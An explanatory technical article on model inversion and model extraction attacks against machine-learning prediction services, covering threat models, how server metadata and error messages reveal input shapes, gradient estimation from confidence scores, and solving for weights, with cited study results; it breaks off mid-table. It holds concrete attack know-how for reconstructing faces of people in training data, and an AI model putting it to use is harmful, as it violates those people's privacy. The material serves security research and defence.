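# Model inversion against prediction services that return only confidence scores

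## Prediction services, confidence scores and model inversion

Model inversion is a family of privacy attacks on machine learning models. An attacker with access to a trained model works backwards from its predictions to private information, such as a patient's genetic marker or the face of someone whose photographs were in the training data. The concern is greatest for prediction services, also called machine learning as a service, through which companies offer trained models over a network. Customers can request predictions but cannot inspect the model or its training data.

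*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) described how the early services worked. A customer uploaded a data set, the provider trained a model on it, and the customer could then open the model to other people's queries, in some cases for a fee. Google set a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries. Of the five offerings that Tramèr and colleagues compared, those from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML returned confidence scores along with the predicted class, while PredictionIO, an open-source framework, did not.

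Suppose, as a running example, that a company has trained a face classifier on photographs of 1,000 people. A customer sends a 64-by-64-pixel image and gets back 1,000 scores, one for each person. These sizes are typical of the research. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked classifiers trained on 30,027 images of 1,000 people, resized to 64 by 64 pixels. The model that an attacker tries to invert is called the target model.

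### From pixels to scores

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels has one brightness value per pixel, 4,096 in all, and a colour image has three times as many. Write *d* for the length of that list and *K* for the number of classes, here 1,000. The classifier is then a function

$$f : \mathbb{R}^d \to [0,1]^K$$

which takes *d* input numbers and returns *K* scores between 0 and 1. The list of scores is the confidence vector, and its *i*-th entry, $f_i(x)$, is the score for person *i* when the input is the image *x*. The predicted label is simply the class with the highest score.

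The scores come out of the last step of the calculation. The network's final layer produces one number per class, called a logit, which can be large or small, positive or negative. A function called softmax then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into scores:

$$f_i(x) = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the scores are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They always sum to 1, which is why people read them as probabilities. Even a picture of a teapot sent to the face classifier produces 1,000 scores that sum to 1, because softmax has no output for "none of these people".

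The gradient of a score is a list of *d* slopes, one per input number, each giving the rate at which the score rises as that number increases slightly. Someone who has the gradient of person 17's score can start from a blank image and repeatedly brighten the pixels with positive slopes and darken those with negative slopes, which will usually raise the score. Computing the gradient exactly requires the model's weights, the internal numbers set during training, which a prediction service normally keeps private.

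### Three levels of access

Han and colleagues sort attacks into three groups by how much of this machinery the attacker can see. Applied to the face classifier, the levels look like this:

| Level of access | What the attacker sees for one image | What else the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| White-box access | All 1,000 scores, the logits and every internal value | The architecture and weights, and so exact gradients |
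| Confidence-only access | All 1,000 scores | No weights, gradients or training data |
| Label-only access | The name of the highest-scoring person | No scores, weights, gradients or training data |

A real service may not match any one row exactly. Yang, Chang and Liang point out in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (2019) that when a service has thousands of classes, returning only the top five or ten scores may be more practical.

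The literature is less consistent than the table, mainly because the term "black-box" is used in different ways. Han and colleagues use it for attackers who read scores, as does *MIBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) applies it to "soft or hard labels", meaning either scores or a bare class. The US standards agency NIST (2025) likewise uses "query access" for both in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. So describing an attack as black-box does not show whether the attacker needed scores.

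The term "black-box" also doesn't specify what else the attacker knows or has. NIST describes black-box attackers as having minimal knowledge of the system, sometimes none, but the black-box attacker of Han and colleagues knows what the target model is for and has a large collection of public face photographs. The meaning of "white-box" varies too. NIST's definition includes knowledge of the training data, whereas in model inversion the attacker has the weights but not the data, since an attacker who already had the data would have little left to recover.

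### What the attacker wants to recover

In their survey *Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) define model inversion as a search for a reverse function that takes the trained model and whatever the attacker already knows, and returns an approximation of the training data or of sensitive characteristics that the model represents. They call the attack "strict" when the attacker has no prior knowledge, and treat this as a limiting case because even the pioneering studies used some extra information. The definition covers attackers with quite different goals.

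Attribute inference fills in one hidden feature of a person whose other features the attacker knows. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) recounts a 2014 example in which a model predicted a patient's starting dose of the drug warfarin from demographic details, medical history and genetic markers. An attacker who knew the dose and everything about the patient except one genetic marker could try each possible value of the marker and keep the one that best explained the dose. In addition to querying the model and knowing these details, the attacker needed statistics on the model's errors and on how common each value was.

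In class reconstruction, the attacker starts from a class and tries to produce a representative input for it. With the face classifier, the attacker knows that a certain person is among the 1,000 and tries to produce a picture of that person's face from the name alone. Fredrikson and colleagues did this by searching for an image with a high score for the chosen name. Their main version used gradients computed from the model itself, and a slower variant estimated the gradients from scores. The result is a likeness, not a copy of a training photograph. NIST similarly describes model inversion in general as producing images that resemble those in the training set, without being able to directly reconstruct the training data. The privacy risk depends on the class, because a recognisable likeness of one person is already private information, while a representative picture of the class "cat" reveals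 nothing about any individual.

Input reconstruction tries to recover the particular input that produced a given set of scores. Yang and colleagues consider online services that score a face for beauty or age, whose users post their scores on social media for fun. An attacker who finds these scores tries to rebuild the photograph behind them. Their attack also requires query access to the same model and a collection of other people's face images. The victim may never have been in the training data, so a provider that trained its model only on public photographs could still expose its customers.

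Two related attacks have different aims from model inversion. Membership inference determines whether a particular record, such as one photograph, was in the training set. Model extraction copies the target model, either by recovering its parameters or by building a replacement that gives nearly the same answers.

### Generators, auxiliary data and surrogate models

Simply adjusting pixels until the confidence score is high tends to fail as a way to reconstruct a face from a deep network. Zhou and colleagues explain that the search ends in images that score highly but look meaningless to people. There are vastly more possible 4,096-pixel images than faces, and a high score alone does not keep the search among the faces.

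Most modern attacks therefore use a generator, a network that turns a short list of random numbers, the latent vector, into a realistic image. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) brought this idea to model inversion in *The Secret Revealer*. They trained a generator on public photographs of people who did not appear in the target model's training data, in competition with a second network that learned to tell generated images from real ones. They then searched over latent vectors instead of pixels for one whose image was realistic and earned a high score for the chosen person. Their attack used white-box access to follow gradients, but an attacker who sees only confidence scores can use them to guide a search of the same space.

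When an attack uses a generator trained on public photographs, the realism of a reconstructed face comes from those photographs, and only the resemblance to a particular person can come from the target model. A sharp, convincing portrait is weak evidence of a leak by itself, because a good generator produces convincing portraits whatever the target model returns.

Those public photographs are the auxiliary data, which is of the same general kind as the private training data but not drawn from it. Yang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who targets a face classifier for 1,000 individuals by collecting pictures of random people from the Internet. The pictures include none of the 1,000, but they show the general layout of a face, such as its outline and the position of the eyes and nose. Experiments often use auxiliary data that is closer to the private data than an outsider could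 expect to obtain. Han and colleagues took their 30,000 auxiliary images from the same celebrity collection as the private ones, using the 9,177 people who were not in the private set. They acknowledge that such a close match is rare in practice, and their attack did less well in a further test with a different collection.

An attacker who lacks the target model's gradients can train a surrogate model instead. The attacker sends many images to the service, records the answers, and trains a local copy to imitate them. Because the attacker knows the copy's weights, they can compute its gradients and use them in place of the target's. This method uses model extraction to perform model inversion, a combination that Tramèr and colleagues anticipated when they called extraction a possible "stepping stone" to attacks on training data. The cost depends partly on the query budget, the number of requests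 the attacker can or does send. At Google's minimum price in 2016, a million queries would have cost $500.

Researchers usually measure whether reconstructions show the right person by attack accuracy, the share that a separate evaluation classifier assigns to the intended class. The classifier must be separate because, as Han and colleagues note, a reconstructed image can overfit the target model, scoring highly because of quirks in that network. They trained their evaluation classifiers on the private photographs, which a real attacker could not do, so an attacker with 20 candidate faces could not use this check to tell which were good. Han and colleagues also showed sample images next to real photographs because the evaluation classifier may not fully represent human judgement.

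### The threat model of 2015

Fredrikson and colleagues set out a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do, for prediction services in which the attacker is an ordinary client and the provider is honest. The attacker does not bypass the login or exploit bugs in the provider's software, because the researchers regarded such break-ins as a known problem and wanted to study a subtler one. The attacker also has neither the training data nor any way to draw fresh samples from the same distribution. When the model is not available for download, the attacker can only send chosen inputs and read the replies. These queries can be adaptive, meaning that each may depend on the answers to earlier ones, which makes a gradual search possible.

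Fredrikson and colleagues also gave the attacker "auxiliary information", meaning statistics on the model's errors and on how often each feature value occurred in the training data. This is different from auxiliary data in the sense of public photographs. They included these statistics because BigML published such figures on the web pages of models that users could query but not download. Their attacks on survey data relied on the statistics, but the attacker reconstructing a face had only a name to start from.

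An attacker who has neither the published statistics nor public photographs, and doesn't know what the model is for, is in the agnostic black-box setting. This attacker sees confidence scores and knows nothing about the data or the model except the dimensions of the inputs and outputs. For the face classifier, these are 4,096 numbers in and 1,000 out. This raises the questions of why an attacker who knows nothing else would know the dimensions, and how much an attacker can learn from 1,000 scores beyond the top-scoring name.

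## Why the attacker is assumed to know the input and output shapes

Research on model inversion assumes that the attacker knows the input and output shapes, mainly because anyone who queries a prediction service is a customer, and customers need to know what to send and how to read the reply. A shape is the size of an input or output along each dimension. For example, the face classifier's input has the shape 64 by 64.

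A simple face classifier multiplies each of the 4,096 brightness values in its input by a separate set of weights, so it cannot run on a list of any other length. If the values are in the wrong order, or range from 0 to 255 when they should range from 0 to 1, the classifier runs but its scores are probably worthless. The provider therefore has to publish the format or convert whatever the customer sends.

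A customer can work out the output shape by counting the classes. Customers pay to find out who is in a picture, and 1,000 scores without names would not tell them, so the provider either returns a name with each score or publishes the order of the classes.

The provider usually cannot tell an attacker from any other customer, so in the threat model of Fredrikson and colleagues, the attacker has whatever information the service's interface exposes. A provider could hide the input and output shapes from attackers only by hiding them from everyone, and then nobody could send a valid picture or interpret the reply.

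Tramèr and colleagues found that in 2016, providers supplied the list of input features and their types for models that customers could query but not download. BigML also supplied the range, mean and standard deviation of each feature. When the researchers attacked their own BigML decision tree from a second account, they first looked up the number, types and ranges of its features in BigML's public gallery.

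### Where the shapes appear in practice

Companies often serve trained models over a network with ready-made software, much of which reports the models' input and output shapes on request. The Open Inference Protocol is a common set of rules for how customers' programs communicate with such servers. Seldon's *Open Inference Protocol* describes it as an industry-wide effort that covers servers such as MLServer and Triton. KServe's *Open Inference Protocol (V2 Inference Protocol)* requires compliant servers to answer metadata requests as well as prediction requests. A metadata request needs only the model's name, and the reply lists the name, data type and shape of every input and output. The reply also identifies the model's framework, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow.

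OpenVINO's *KServe compatible RESTful API* includes an example request for an image classifier called ResNet. The reply gives the input shape as [1, 224, 224, 3] and the output shape as [1, 1000], which means the model takes one picture at a time, with 224 rows, 224 columns and three colour values per pixel, and returns 1,000 scores. From this one short request, an attacker would learn that *d* is 150,528 and *K* is 1,000.

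Under the protocol, the customer includes the shape of each input in the prediction request, and the server includes the shape of each output in the response. A provider that switched off metadata requests would still reveal the output shape with every prediction.

TensorFlow Serving, another widely used server, has its own format and a separate metadata address for each model, as TensorFlow's *RESTful API* describes. OpenVINO's *RESTful API* gives an example in this format for a person detector with an input shape of 1 by 3 by 400 by 600. The three colour values come before the rows and columns here but last in the ResNet example, so an attacker who mixed up the two orders would send scrambled pictures.

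Error messages can also contain the input shape. In *Triton server getting error*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user sent 640 by 640 images to a model exported for 800 by 800. The server returned the error "Expected [1,3,800,800], got [1,3,640,640]". Such a message helps developers find mistakes, but it also lets an attacker learn the right shape from one wrong guess.

A provider could instead send a refusal with no details, but this would not protect the shape for long. In *From Head to Tail*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked publicly available face recognition models, most of which took images of 224 by 224 or 160 by 160 pixels. They put the price of commercial face recognition at $0.001 or more per call. At that minimum price, an attacker could try 100 sizes for ten cents.

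The same holds for models that don't work with images. NVIDIA's *Passing Data to Triton Inference Server* describes a fraud-detection model with four inputs, including a table of features. The model's configuration fixes the number of features per row but sets the number of rows to -1, which means "any number". A variable size like this doesn't hinder an attacker, who can choose any value.

These are features of server software, and a company can put its own gateway in front of the server and pass on only prediction requests. Its customers would then need to get the format from the company's documentation or from a client program that prepares requests for them, and an attacker could use either.

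### What three large vision services return

Amazon, Microsoft and Google let a company train an image classifier on its own labelled pictures and then request predictions from it. The services differ in how much of the confidence vector they return.

By default, Amazon Rekognition Custom Labels returns only the labels that pass a threshold, which the service sets for each label during training, according to AWS's *DetectCustomLabels*. The caller can override these thresholds by setting a minimum confidence in the request, and a value of 0 returns every label. Setting a maximum number of results returns only the top few. The service remains available, since the closures of April 2026 affect only streaming video and bulk image analysis, and only for new customers, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*.

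Azure Custom Vision returns a list of tags, each with a probability, as documented in Microsoft's *Custom Vision Prediction 3.1*. In a Microsoft tutorial on dog breeds, the reply lists five breeds, from 97.11% for the American Staffordshire terrier to 0.00% for the "shorkie". The five figures total 100%, so the reply appears to be the full confidence vector. Microsoft plans to retire the service but will fully support existing customers until 25 September 2028, according to *What is Custom Vision?*

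Google's image classifiers also attach a confidence score to each label. Google Cloud's *Interpret prediction results from image classification models* leaves customers to decide how high a score must be before they accept the label.

| Service | Reply | Who decides which scores to drop |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition Custom Labels (AWS) | By default, only labels above a threshold, each with a confidence from 0 to 100 | The caller, who can ask for every label or only the top few |
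| Azure Custom Vision (Microsoft) | Tags with probabilities, including very low ones in the tutorial | The caller, after the scores arrive |
| Google Cloud image classification (Google Cloud) | Labels with confidence scores | The caller, who chooses what score to accept |

The caller in this table is often the company that trained the model, not the attacker. Amazon's service requires permission to request predictions, which that company will usually hold. Outsiders then reach the model through the company's website or app, which may show them only part of the service's output. The sample code in Microsoft's *Create an image classification client application* prints only tags with a probability above 0.5. If the probabilities sum to 1, at most one tag can exceed 0.5, so an app built on the sample would show its users either one tag with its score or nothing. Researchers assume the attacker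 has confidence-only access, which is realistic for someone with direct access to these services but less certain for a user of an app built on them.

### The agnostic black-box setting

The input and output shapes are the one thing every customer has, so they are a natural minimum for an attacker's knowledge. Aïvodji, Gambs and Ther (2019) formalized this minimum in *GAMIN*. Unlike an ordinary black-box attacker, who may know something about the training data or the model's architecture, their attacker doesn't know even the data's general distribution. The attacker knows only the dimensions and has to get everything else from queries.

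An attacker needs the input dimensions to send a first query. The attacker can then fill an input of the right size with random numbers and observe the output. The GAMIN attack sends the target model pure noise, along with images from a generator that it trains at the same time as a local copy of the target. The generator's output must match the target's input in both size and range of values, so the attack also uses the range, which service documentation normally includes.

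Aïvodji and colleagues took some care to exclude other knowledge. They used the same two network designs against every target, and deliberately gave the local copy a different architecture from the targets. The attack still assumes something about the data, because a clean-up step after training filters the generator's results as pictures, which makes sense only if neighbouring values belong together. The input shape makes this a reasonable guess, since an input of 224 by 224 by 3 is almost certainly a colour picture. The output shape is less informative, since 1,000 scores could stand for people, dog breeds or anything else.

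Aïvodji and colleagues call this arguably the hardest setting for an attacker. It is probably harder than what most real attackers face, because a service that publishes its shapes usually publishes its class names too. The setting is still a useful baseline because any customer with confidence-only access can use an attack that succeeds with only the shapes and scores, whereas an attack that depends on public photographs is limited to attackers who can find suitable ones.

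Researchers still assume that attackers know the input and output shapes. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) studies membership inference against services that return a label and an explanation of the prediction, without confidence scores. The attacker does not know the model's weights but knows each feature's type and valid range and the set of possible output classes. This is the same assumption, extended to include the ranges and class names. The attack is not agnostic, because the attacker also needs a small set of records, as few as about 30, whose membership in the training data is already known.

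### When the service hides part of the shape

Customers must know the service's input and output formats to use it, but the model itself may use different ones. An attacker who knows the service's formats therefore does not always know the model's.

If a reply lists only the top few classes, the attacker can't read the total number of classes, *K*, from it. Yang and colleagues suggest estimating *K* by sending many inputs and counting the distinct classes returned, even if each reply contains only one. This count can't exceed *K*, but it can fall far below it. Li and colleagues ran 20,000 generated faces through a recognition model that covered 8,631 people, and 65.9% of those people were not the top match for any face. An attacker counting distinct top matches would have estimated *K* at about 2,900. Doubling the number of faces to 40,000 only slightly reduced the share of missing people.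 Replies listing the top five or ten matches would presumably have revealed more of them.

How much it matters if the attacker undercounts the classes depends on the attack. Yang and colleagues substitute zeros for the scores that a reply leaves out, so a class that never appears can be treated as one more zero. But an undercount is a problem for an attacker who wants to reconstruct a particular person's face if it leaves out that person's class, because none of the replies would show that the model has a class for them.

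The length of the confidence vector may also differ from the number of classes. Fredrikson and colleagues describe models that return one fewer score than there are classes. With two classes, for instance, a single score of 0.8 for "yes" implies 0.2 for "no". Anyone who knows the class names can easily see that a score has been left out.

Many services accept ordinary image files and resize them. Amazon's takes any PNG or JPEG up to a size limit, so customers don't need to know the model's input resolution. Servers that follow the TensorFlow format can also hide this resolution. In one TensorFlow example, a classifier declares its input as a string, which could hold an encoded image file but has no pixel dimensions.

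Tramèr and colleagues have a useful way of describing this. They call a query direct if the customer's input goes straight into the model, and indirect if the service transforms it first. Write *M* for the file that the customer sends, ex(*M*) for the transformed version and *f* for the model. The customer then sees

$$g(M) = f(\mathrm{ex}(M))$$

and never sees *f* on its own. An attacker can simply treat *g* as the target model. Its input format is public by the original argument, and the sizes inside it don't need to be.

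The attacker loses detail because many different files can produce the same transformed input. Suppose a service shrinks pictures from 640 by 640 pixels to 64 by 64 by averaging. Each pixel the model receives is then the average of a block of 100 original pixels, and the scores contain no information about differences within a block that leave its average unchanged. If a reconstruction shows individual eyelashes at the larger size, that detail came from the generator.

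The transformation may be more complicated than resizing. In 2016 Amazon's service sorted numeric features into bins, with boundaries chosen so that each bin held an equal share of the training records. Amazon documented such steps only in part. Tramèr and colleagues found the boundaries by varying one feature across its range and noting where the model's output changed. On a model with this kind of binning and a second transformation for categories, they needed 1,485 queries, 149 seconds and $0.15 to find the bins and copy the model, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. The bin boundaries were themselves private information, because they showed how the training data was distributed. These were logistic regression models, which are much simpler than a face classifier, so the result shows that hidden preprocessing can be discovered but not that doing so will always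 take so little time and money.

A service may also adjust the scores before it returns them. BigML derived the confidence for a decision tree from a statistical confidence interval, so the number could differ from the share of training records with the predicted label. Such an adjustment changes what the numbers mean but not the shape of the output. An attack that only looks for higher scores should still work if the adjustment keeps their order. An attack that assumes the scores come straight from softmax may need changing.

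Some replies identify classes only by number. TensorFlow's format allows a label to be an empty string, and the basic prediction reply in KServe's protocol is a list of numbers with a shape. Honest customers then need to get the key that matches numbers to names from somewhere else. An attacker without the key could still try to reconstruct class 17, but would not know in advance whose face to expect.

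### What class names add

An attacker can use the class names returned with the scores to infer the target model's task, as well as to choose a target. Han and colleagues justify assuming that the attacker knows the model's purpose by saying that this information is generally available and "can be easily inferred from the classes of the output". They add that an attacker who knows the task can obtain public data for the same task.

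In the running example, a reply with 1,000 personal names strongly suggests a face classifier, so the attacker collects photographs of faces. If the reply had listed dog breeds, the attacker would have collected pictures of dogs. If it had contained only the numbers 1 to 1,000, it would be unclear what to collect. The names can also be private information, because they normally identify the people whose photographs were used to train the classifier.

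Yang and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker trains on the wrong kind of data. Their target was a classifier trained on the faces of 530 people. They trained one inversion network on photographs of other celebrities and another on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures of things such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The first rebuilt recognisable faces of people who were not in its training data. The second gave much poorer results, which the researchers attribute to the classifier being unable to extract meaningful features from such pictures. They judged the images by eye, but the difference supports the idea that knowing the task matters.

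OpenVINO's server can include class names, such as "cat" and "dog", in its metadata. If a provider fills in this field, a single metadata reply gives the attacker the input and output shapes and a strong hint about the task before they send any images.

### What the main attacks assume

Most attacks on models behind a service go beyond the agnostic setting. The table covers five studies that later sections discuss in more detail. Han and colleagues developed the RLB-MI attack, and Li and colleagues developed SMILE.

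| Attack | What the attacker tries to recover | What the attacker needs beyond shapes and scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015, attribute inference | One hidden feature of a known person | The person's other features and known outcome, how common each feature value is in the training data, and statistics on the model's errors |
| Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015, faces (slower variant) | A likeness of one person | The person's name, to pick the class |
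| Yang and colleagues, 2019 | The input behind a set of scores, or a typical input for a class | Public data of the same general kind, plus the victim's scores when rebuilding a particular input |
| GAMIN (Aïvodji and colleagues), 2019 | A typical input for a class | Nothing except the range of input values |
| RLB-MI (Han and colleagues), 2023 | A likeness of one person | The task, and public face photographs to train a generator |
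| SMILE (Li and colleagues), 2025 | A likeness of one person | The application domain, a recognition model pre-trained on any set of faces, and a publicly available face generator |

GAMIN fits the agnostic setting most closely. Fredrikson and colleagues' slower face attack also needs very little information, but they ran their face attacks on simple networks. Aïvodji and colleagues designed GAMIN partly because they knew of no such attack on convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

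SMILE's assumptions may be among the easiest to meet, although they look the most demanding. Li and colleagues point out that pre-trained face recognition models and face generators are free to download, and their attacker does not need to know how the target model was built or trained. With these extra models, the attack needs only about 5% as many queries as the best earlier attacks with confidence-only access. An attribute-inference attacker, by contrast, needs detailed knowledge of one particular person, which can't be downloaded.

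The entry "public face photographs" also covers a wide range, from the closely matched photographs in Han and colleagues' main tests to an unrelated collection. Li and colleagues used the harder case in their main experiments, with the generator and the target model trained on different collections. Two attacks can therefore have the same entry in the last column even though one attacker's photographs match the private data much more closely.

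## What a confidence score reveals that a label does not

A label chosen from *K* classes carries at most log₂(*K*) bits of information, which is just under 10 bits for the face classifier in the running example, with its 1,000 names. A confidence vector gives *K* − 1 free numbers, here 999, because the last score follows from the others.

The number of bits a confidence score can carry depends on how many digits the service reports. Tramèr and colleagues found that BigML reported scores to five decimal places and Amazon to 16 significant digits. For a two-class model, a label carries at most one bit, while a score with five decimal places has 100,001 possible values and can carry up to 16.6 bits.

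These are upper limits, and a classifier that returned nearly the same scores for every input would reveal little at any precision. For model inversion, it matters more that most models' scores change gradually as the input changes. Suppose an attacker who wants person 17's face tries two pictures, and the service labels both as person 400. The labels give no reason to prefer either picture. If the pictures score 0.02 and 0.03 for person 17, the second is the better one to continue from.

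*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) ranks five kinds of reply by how much they reveal, from least to most: the label alone, the top label with its score, the top few labels with their scores, all labels with their scores, and the raw logits. The full set of confidence scores reveals only slightly less than the logits.

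### Recovering logit differences

Dividing one softmax score by another cancels the sum that both have as their denominator, and taking natural logarithms leaves

$$\log f_i(x) - \log f_j(x) = z_i - z_j$$

In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the scores to three decimals are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The logarithms of 0.665/0.245 and 0.245/0.090 are both 1.00, which matches the gaps between the logits.

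The confidence scores don't reveal the logits' absolute values. For example, logits of 7, 6 and 5 produce the same scores as logits of 3, 2 and 1. This doesn't hinder an attacker, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change any score.

A label hides more about the logits than a confidence score does. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that multiplying all the logits by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged. For example, multiplying logits of 2, 1 and 0 by 10 keeps the same label but raises the winning score from 0.67 to 0.99995.

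The formula for logit differences applies only to softmax. Some services used one-vs-rest, which trains a separate yes-or-no model for each class and rescales their outputs to sum to 1. Tramèr and colleagues inferred from repeated attempts to copy models that Amazon used softmax and BigML used one-vs-rest. They could not have told the two schemes apart from labels alone, because both pick the class with the largest logit.

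### Estimating gradients from scores

An attacker who lacks the model's weights can't calculate the gradient of a score but can measure it. The attacker raises one input number by a small amount *h* and records the score, lowers the same number by *h* and records the score again, and divides the difference by 2*h*:

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j} \approx \frac{f_i(x + h e_j) - f_i(x - h e_j)}{2h}$$

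Here $e_j$ is a list with 1 in position *j* and 0 everywhere else. This estimate, called a central difference, takes two queries per input number, so a full gradient needs 2*d* queries, or 8,192 for a picture of 4,096 pixels. Comparing each raised version with the unchanged picture takes only *d* + 1 queries but is usually less accurate for the same *h*.

Consider a small model with two inputs and two classes, in which the score for class 1 is

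$$p = \sigma(2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

At the input (0, 0) the score is 0.622. Raising the first number to 0.1 gives 0.668, and lowering it to −0.1 gives 0.574. Dividing the difference between these last two scores, 0.094, by the difference between their inputs, 0.2, gives a slope of 0.47, which agrees with the exact value to two decimals. All three inputs have the same label, so the same calculation on labels would give a slope of zero.

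Each reply from the face classifier contains all 1,000 scores, so the same 8,192 queries give the gradient of every person's score at that picture. An attacker who wants several faces can therefore use the first round of queries for all of them. After that, the searches move to different pictures, and each needs its own queries.

Fredrikson and colleagues worked with pictures of 10,304 pixels and put the time per query at about 70 milliseconds. At that rate, one gradient takes 20,608 queries and 24 minutes. Reconstructing a face from either of their two more complex networks took thousands of steps, which they estimated would take 50 to 80 days with measured gradients. Searching over a generator's latent vector takes far fewer queries per gradient, because *d* is then the length of that vector. With 100 latent numbers, a gradient takes 200 queries.

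### When the estimates fail

Gradient estimates become unreliable when a score is close to 0 or 1. In a two-class model, the score *p* changes with the logit difference at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the score is 0.5 but about 0.00001 when the score is 0.99999. If the service reports five decimals, a small change to the input then leaves the reported score unchanged, and the estimated gradient is zero.

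Taking logarithms before subtracting can help, because logit differences keep changing at a steady rate when the scores barely move. The attacker needs the small scores in full, such as 0.0000000032, because a score rounded to 0.00000 is unusable. Such rounding is likely to be common with the face classifier, whose 1,000 scores average exactly 0.001.

With scores printed to five decimals, rounding can shift the estimated slope by up to 0.000005/*h*. For the small model above, *h* = 0.1 limits this error to 0.00005, whereas *h* = 0.00001 allows an error of 0.5, which is larger than the slope itself. But if *h* is too large, the score no longer follows a straight line between the two inputs. A provider can worsen this trade-off for the attacker by rounding scores more coarsely.

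Decision trees have no useful gradient. A tree sends each input through a series of tests to a leaf, and every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same scores. Fredrikson and colleagues explain that these scores are usually the shares of each class among the training records at that leaf, so a leaf with 89 records of one class and 11 of another returns 0.89 and 0.11. A small change to the input doesn't change the scores unless it crosses one of the tree's thresholds.

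The scores still help an attacker tell leaves apart. Tramèr and colleagues looked for a tree's thresholds the same way they looked for Amazon's bin boundaries, by varying one feature at a time. In their illustration, an input with a size of 50 stays in the same leaf for sizes above 40 and up to 60, so the search finds thresholds at 40 and 60. With labels alone, the attacker would miss any threshold between two leaves of the same class.

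The attack can also miss a threshold when two leaves return the same label and the same score. A tree built from a survey about steak had 193 leaves but gave only 28 distinct replies. The basic attack produced a copy that agreed with this tree on 92% of test records. A better version used 4,013 queries and matched the tree on every input tested. Besides scores and shapes, both versions needed the range of each feature, and the better one also needed the service to accept queries with some features missing.

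### Solving for a model's weights

For some models, an attacker can skip gradients and calculate the weights directly. The simplest case is logistic regression, a two-class model that multiplies each input number by a weight, adds a constant *b*, and converts the total into a score with the function σ above. Reversing that last step gives the log-odds of the score:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

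The right-hand side is linear in the input, so each query gives one linear equation in the *d* weights and *b*. Tramèr and colleagues note that *d* + 1 queries are necessary and sufficient, provided no equation follows from the others. The attacker can choose all the inputs in advance and send them in one batch.

The small model above is a logistic regression with *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = 0.5. An attacker who doesn't know these values can find them with three queries:

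| Input | Score for class 1 | Log-odds | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | 0 |

The input (0, 0) removes both weights from the equation, so its log-odds are *b* = 0.5. The input (1, 0) adds only the first weight to *b*, so that weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. The input (0, 1) adds only the second weight, which is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. The attacker now has the whole model and can calculate any score or gradient without contacting the service again.

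The labels 1, 1 and 0 are consistent with many other models, such as one with weights (1, −1) and a constant of 0.1. More label queries would narrow down the boundary between the classes, but they could never distinguish the true model from one with weights (4, −2) and a constant of 1, because doubling the weights and the constant leaves every label the same.

Finding the boundary from labels is also slow, whereas one score gives an exact equation straight away. A method by Lowd and Meek, which Tramèr and colleagues tested, starts from two inputs with different labels and repeatedly queries the midpoint of the stretch in which the label must change. Each query halves that stretch, so ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the starting distance.

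With more than two classes, the logarithm of the ratio between two softmax scores is again linear in the input. Each reply gives *K* − 1 linear equations, and in principle *d* + 1 replies with exact scores would determine every difference between the classes' weights. Tramèr and colleagues instead numerically adjusted a copy of the model until its scores matched the replies. This method also works for one-vs-rest models and small neural networks, although the copy of a network may not fully match the original.

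### Results on the services of 2016

Tramèr and colleagues tested these attacks on models they trained themselves, some on their own computers and some in their own accounts with the providers. Copying a model of handwritten digits on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds and cost seven cents, and the copy gave the same label as the original on every test input. The number of queries depends on the size of the model, not the training set, so a model trained on millions of records can take as few queries to copy as one trained on hundreds.

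They also measured how many more queries an attacker needs when the service returns only labels. The table gives averages over several data sets, with the share of test inputs on which the copy agreed with the target:

| Target model | With confidence scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 queries, 100% agreement | 827 queries, over 99% agreement |
| Softmax regression, three or more classes | 260 queries, 100% agreement | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% agreement |
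| Neural network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 queries, over 99.9% agreement | 108,200 queries, 99.2% agreement |

For two-class models, Lowd and Meek's method was more accurate than the label attack in the table when it had enough queries, but it needed about 2,050, or 50 times as many as the attack that used scores. Withholding scores therefore made these small models more expensive to copy, but 2,050 queries would still have cost only about a dollar at Google's minimum price in 2016.

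For equation solving, the attacker must know the type of model, because the type determines which equations to solve. Tramèr and colleagues got most of this information from the services and their documentation. They guessed the rest, built a copy of the model and checked it against further replies. An attacker can test several guesses against the same replies, so a wrong guess takes more computing time but no extra queries.

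### Copying a face model and then inverting the copy

Tramèr and colleagues used this approach to make model inversion more efficient. They targeted the simplest face classifier from Fredrikson and colleagues' study, a softmax regression trained on pictures of 40 people. The model had 412,160 weights, one for each combination of 10,304 pixels and 40 classes. They sent 41,216 queries in a single batch, fitted a copy to the replies, and ran the white-box inversion attack on the copy. The reconstructed faces were visually indistinguishable from those the same attack produced with the real model.

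They compared this with inverting the service directly, using measured gradients:

| | Inverting the service directly | Copying first, then inverting the copy |
|---|---|---|
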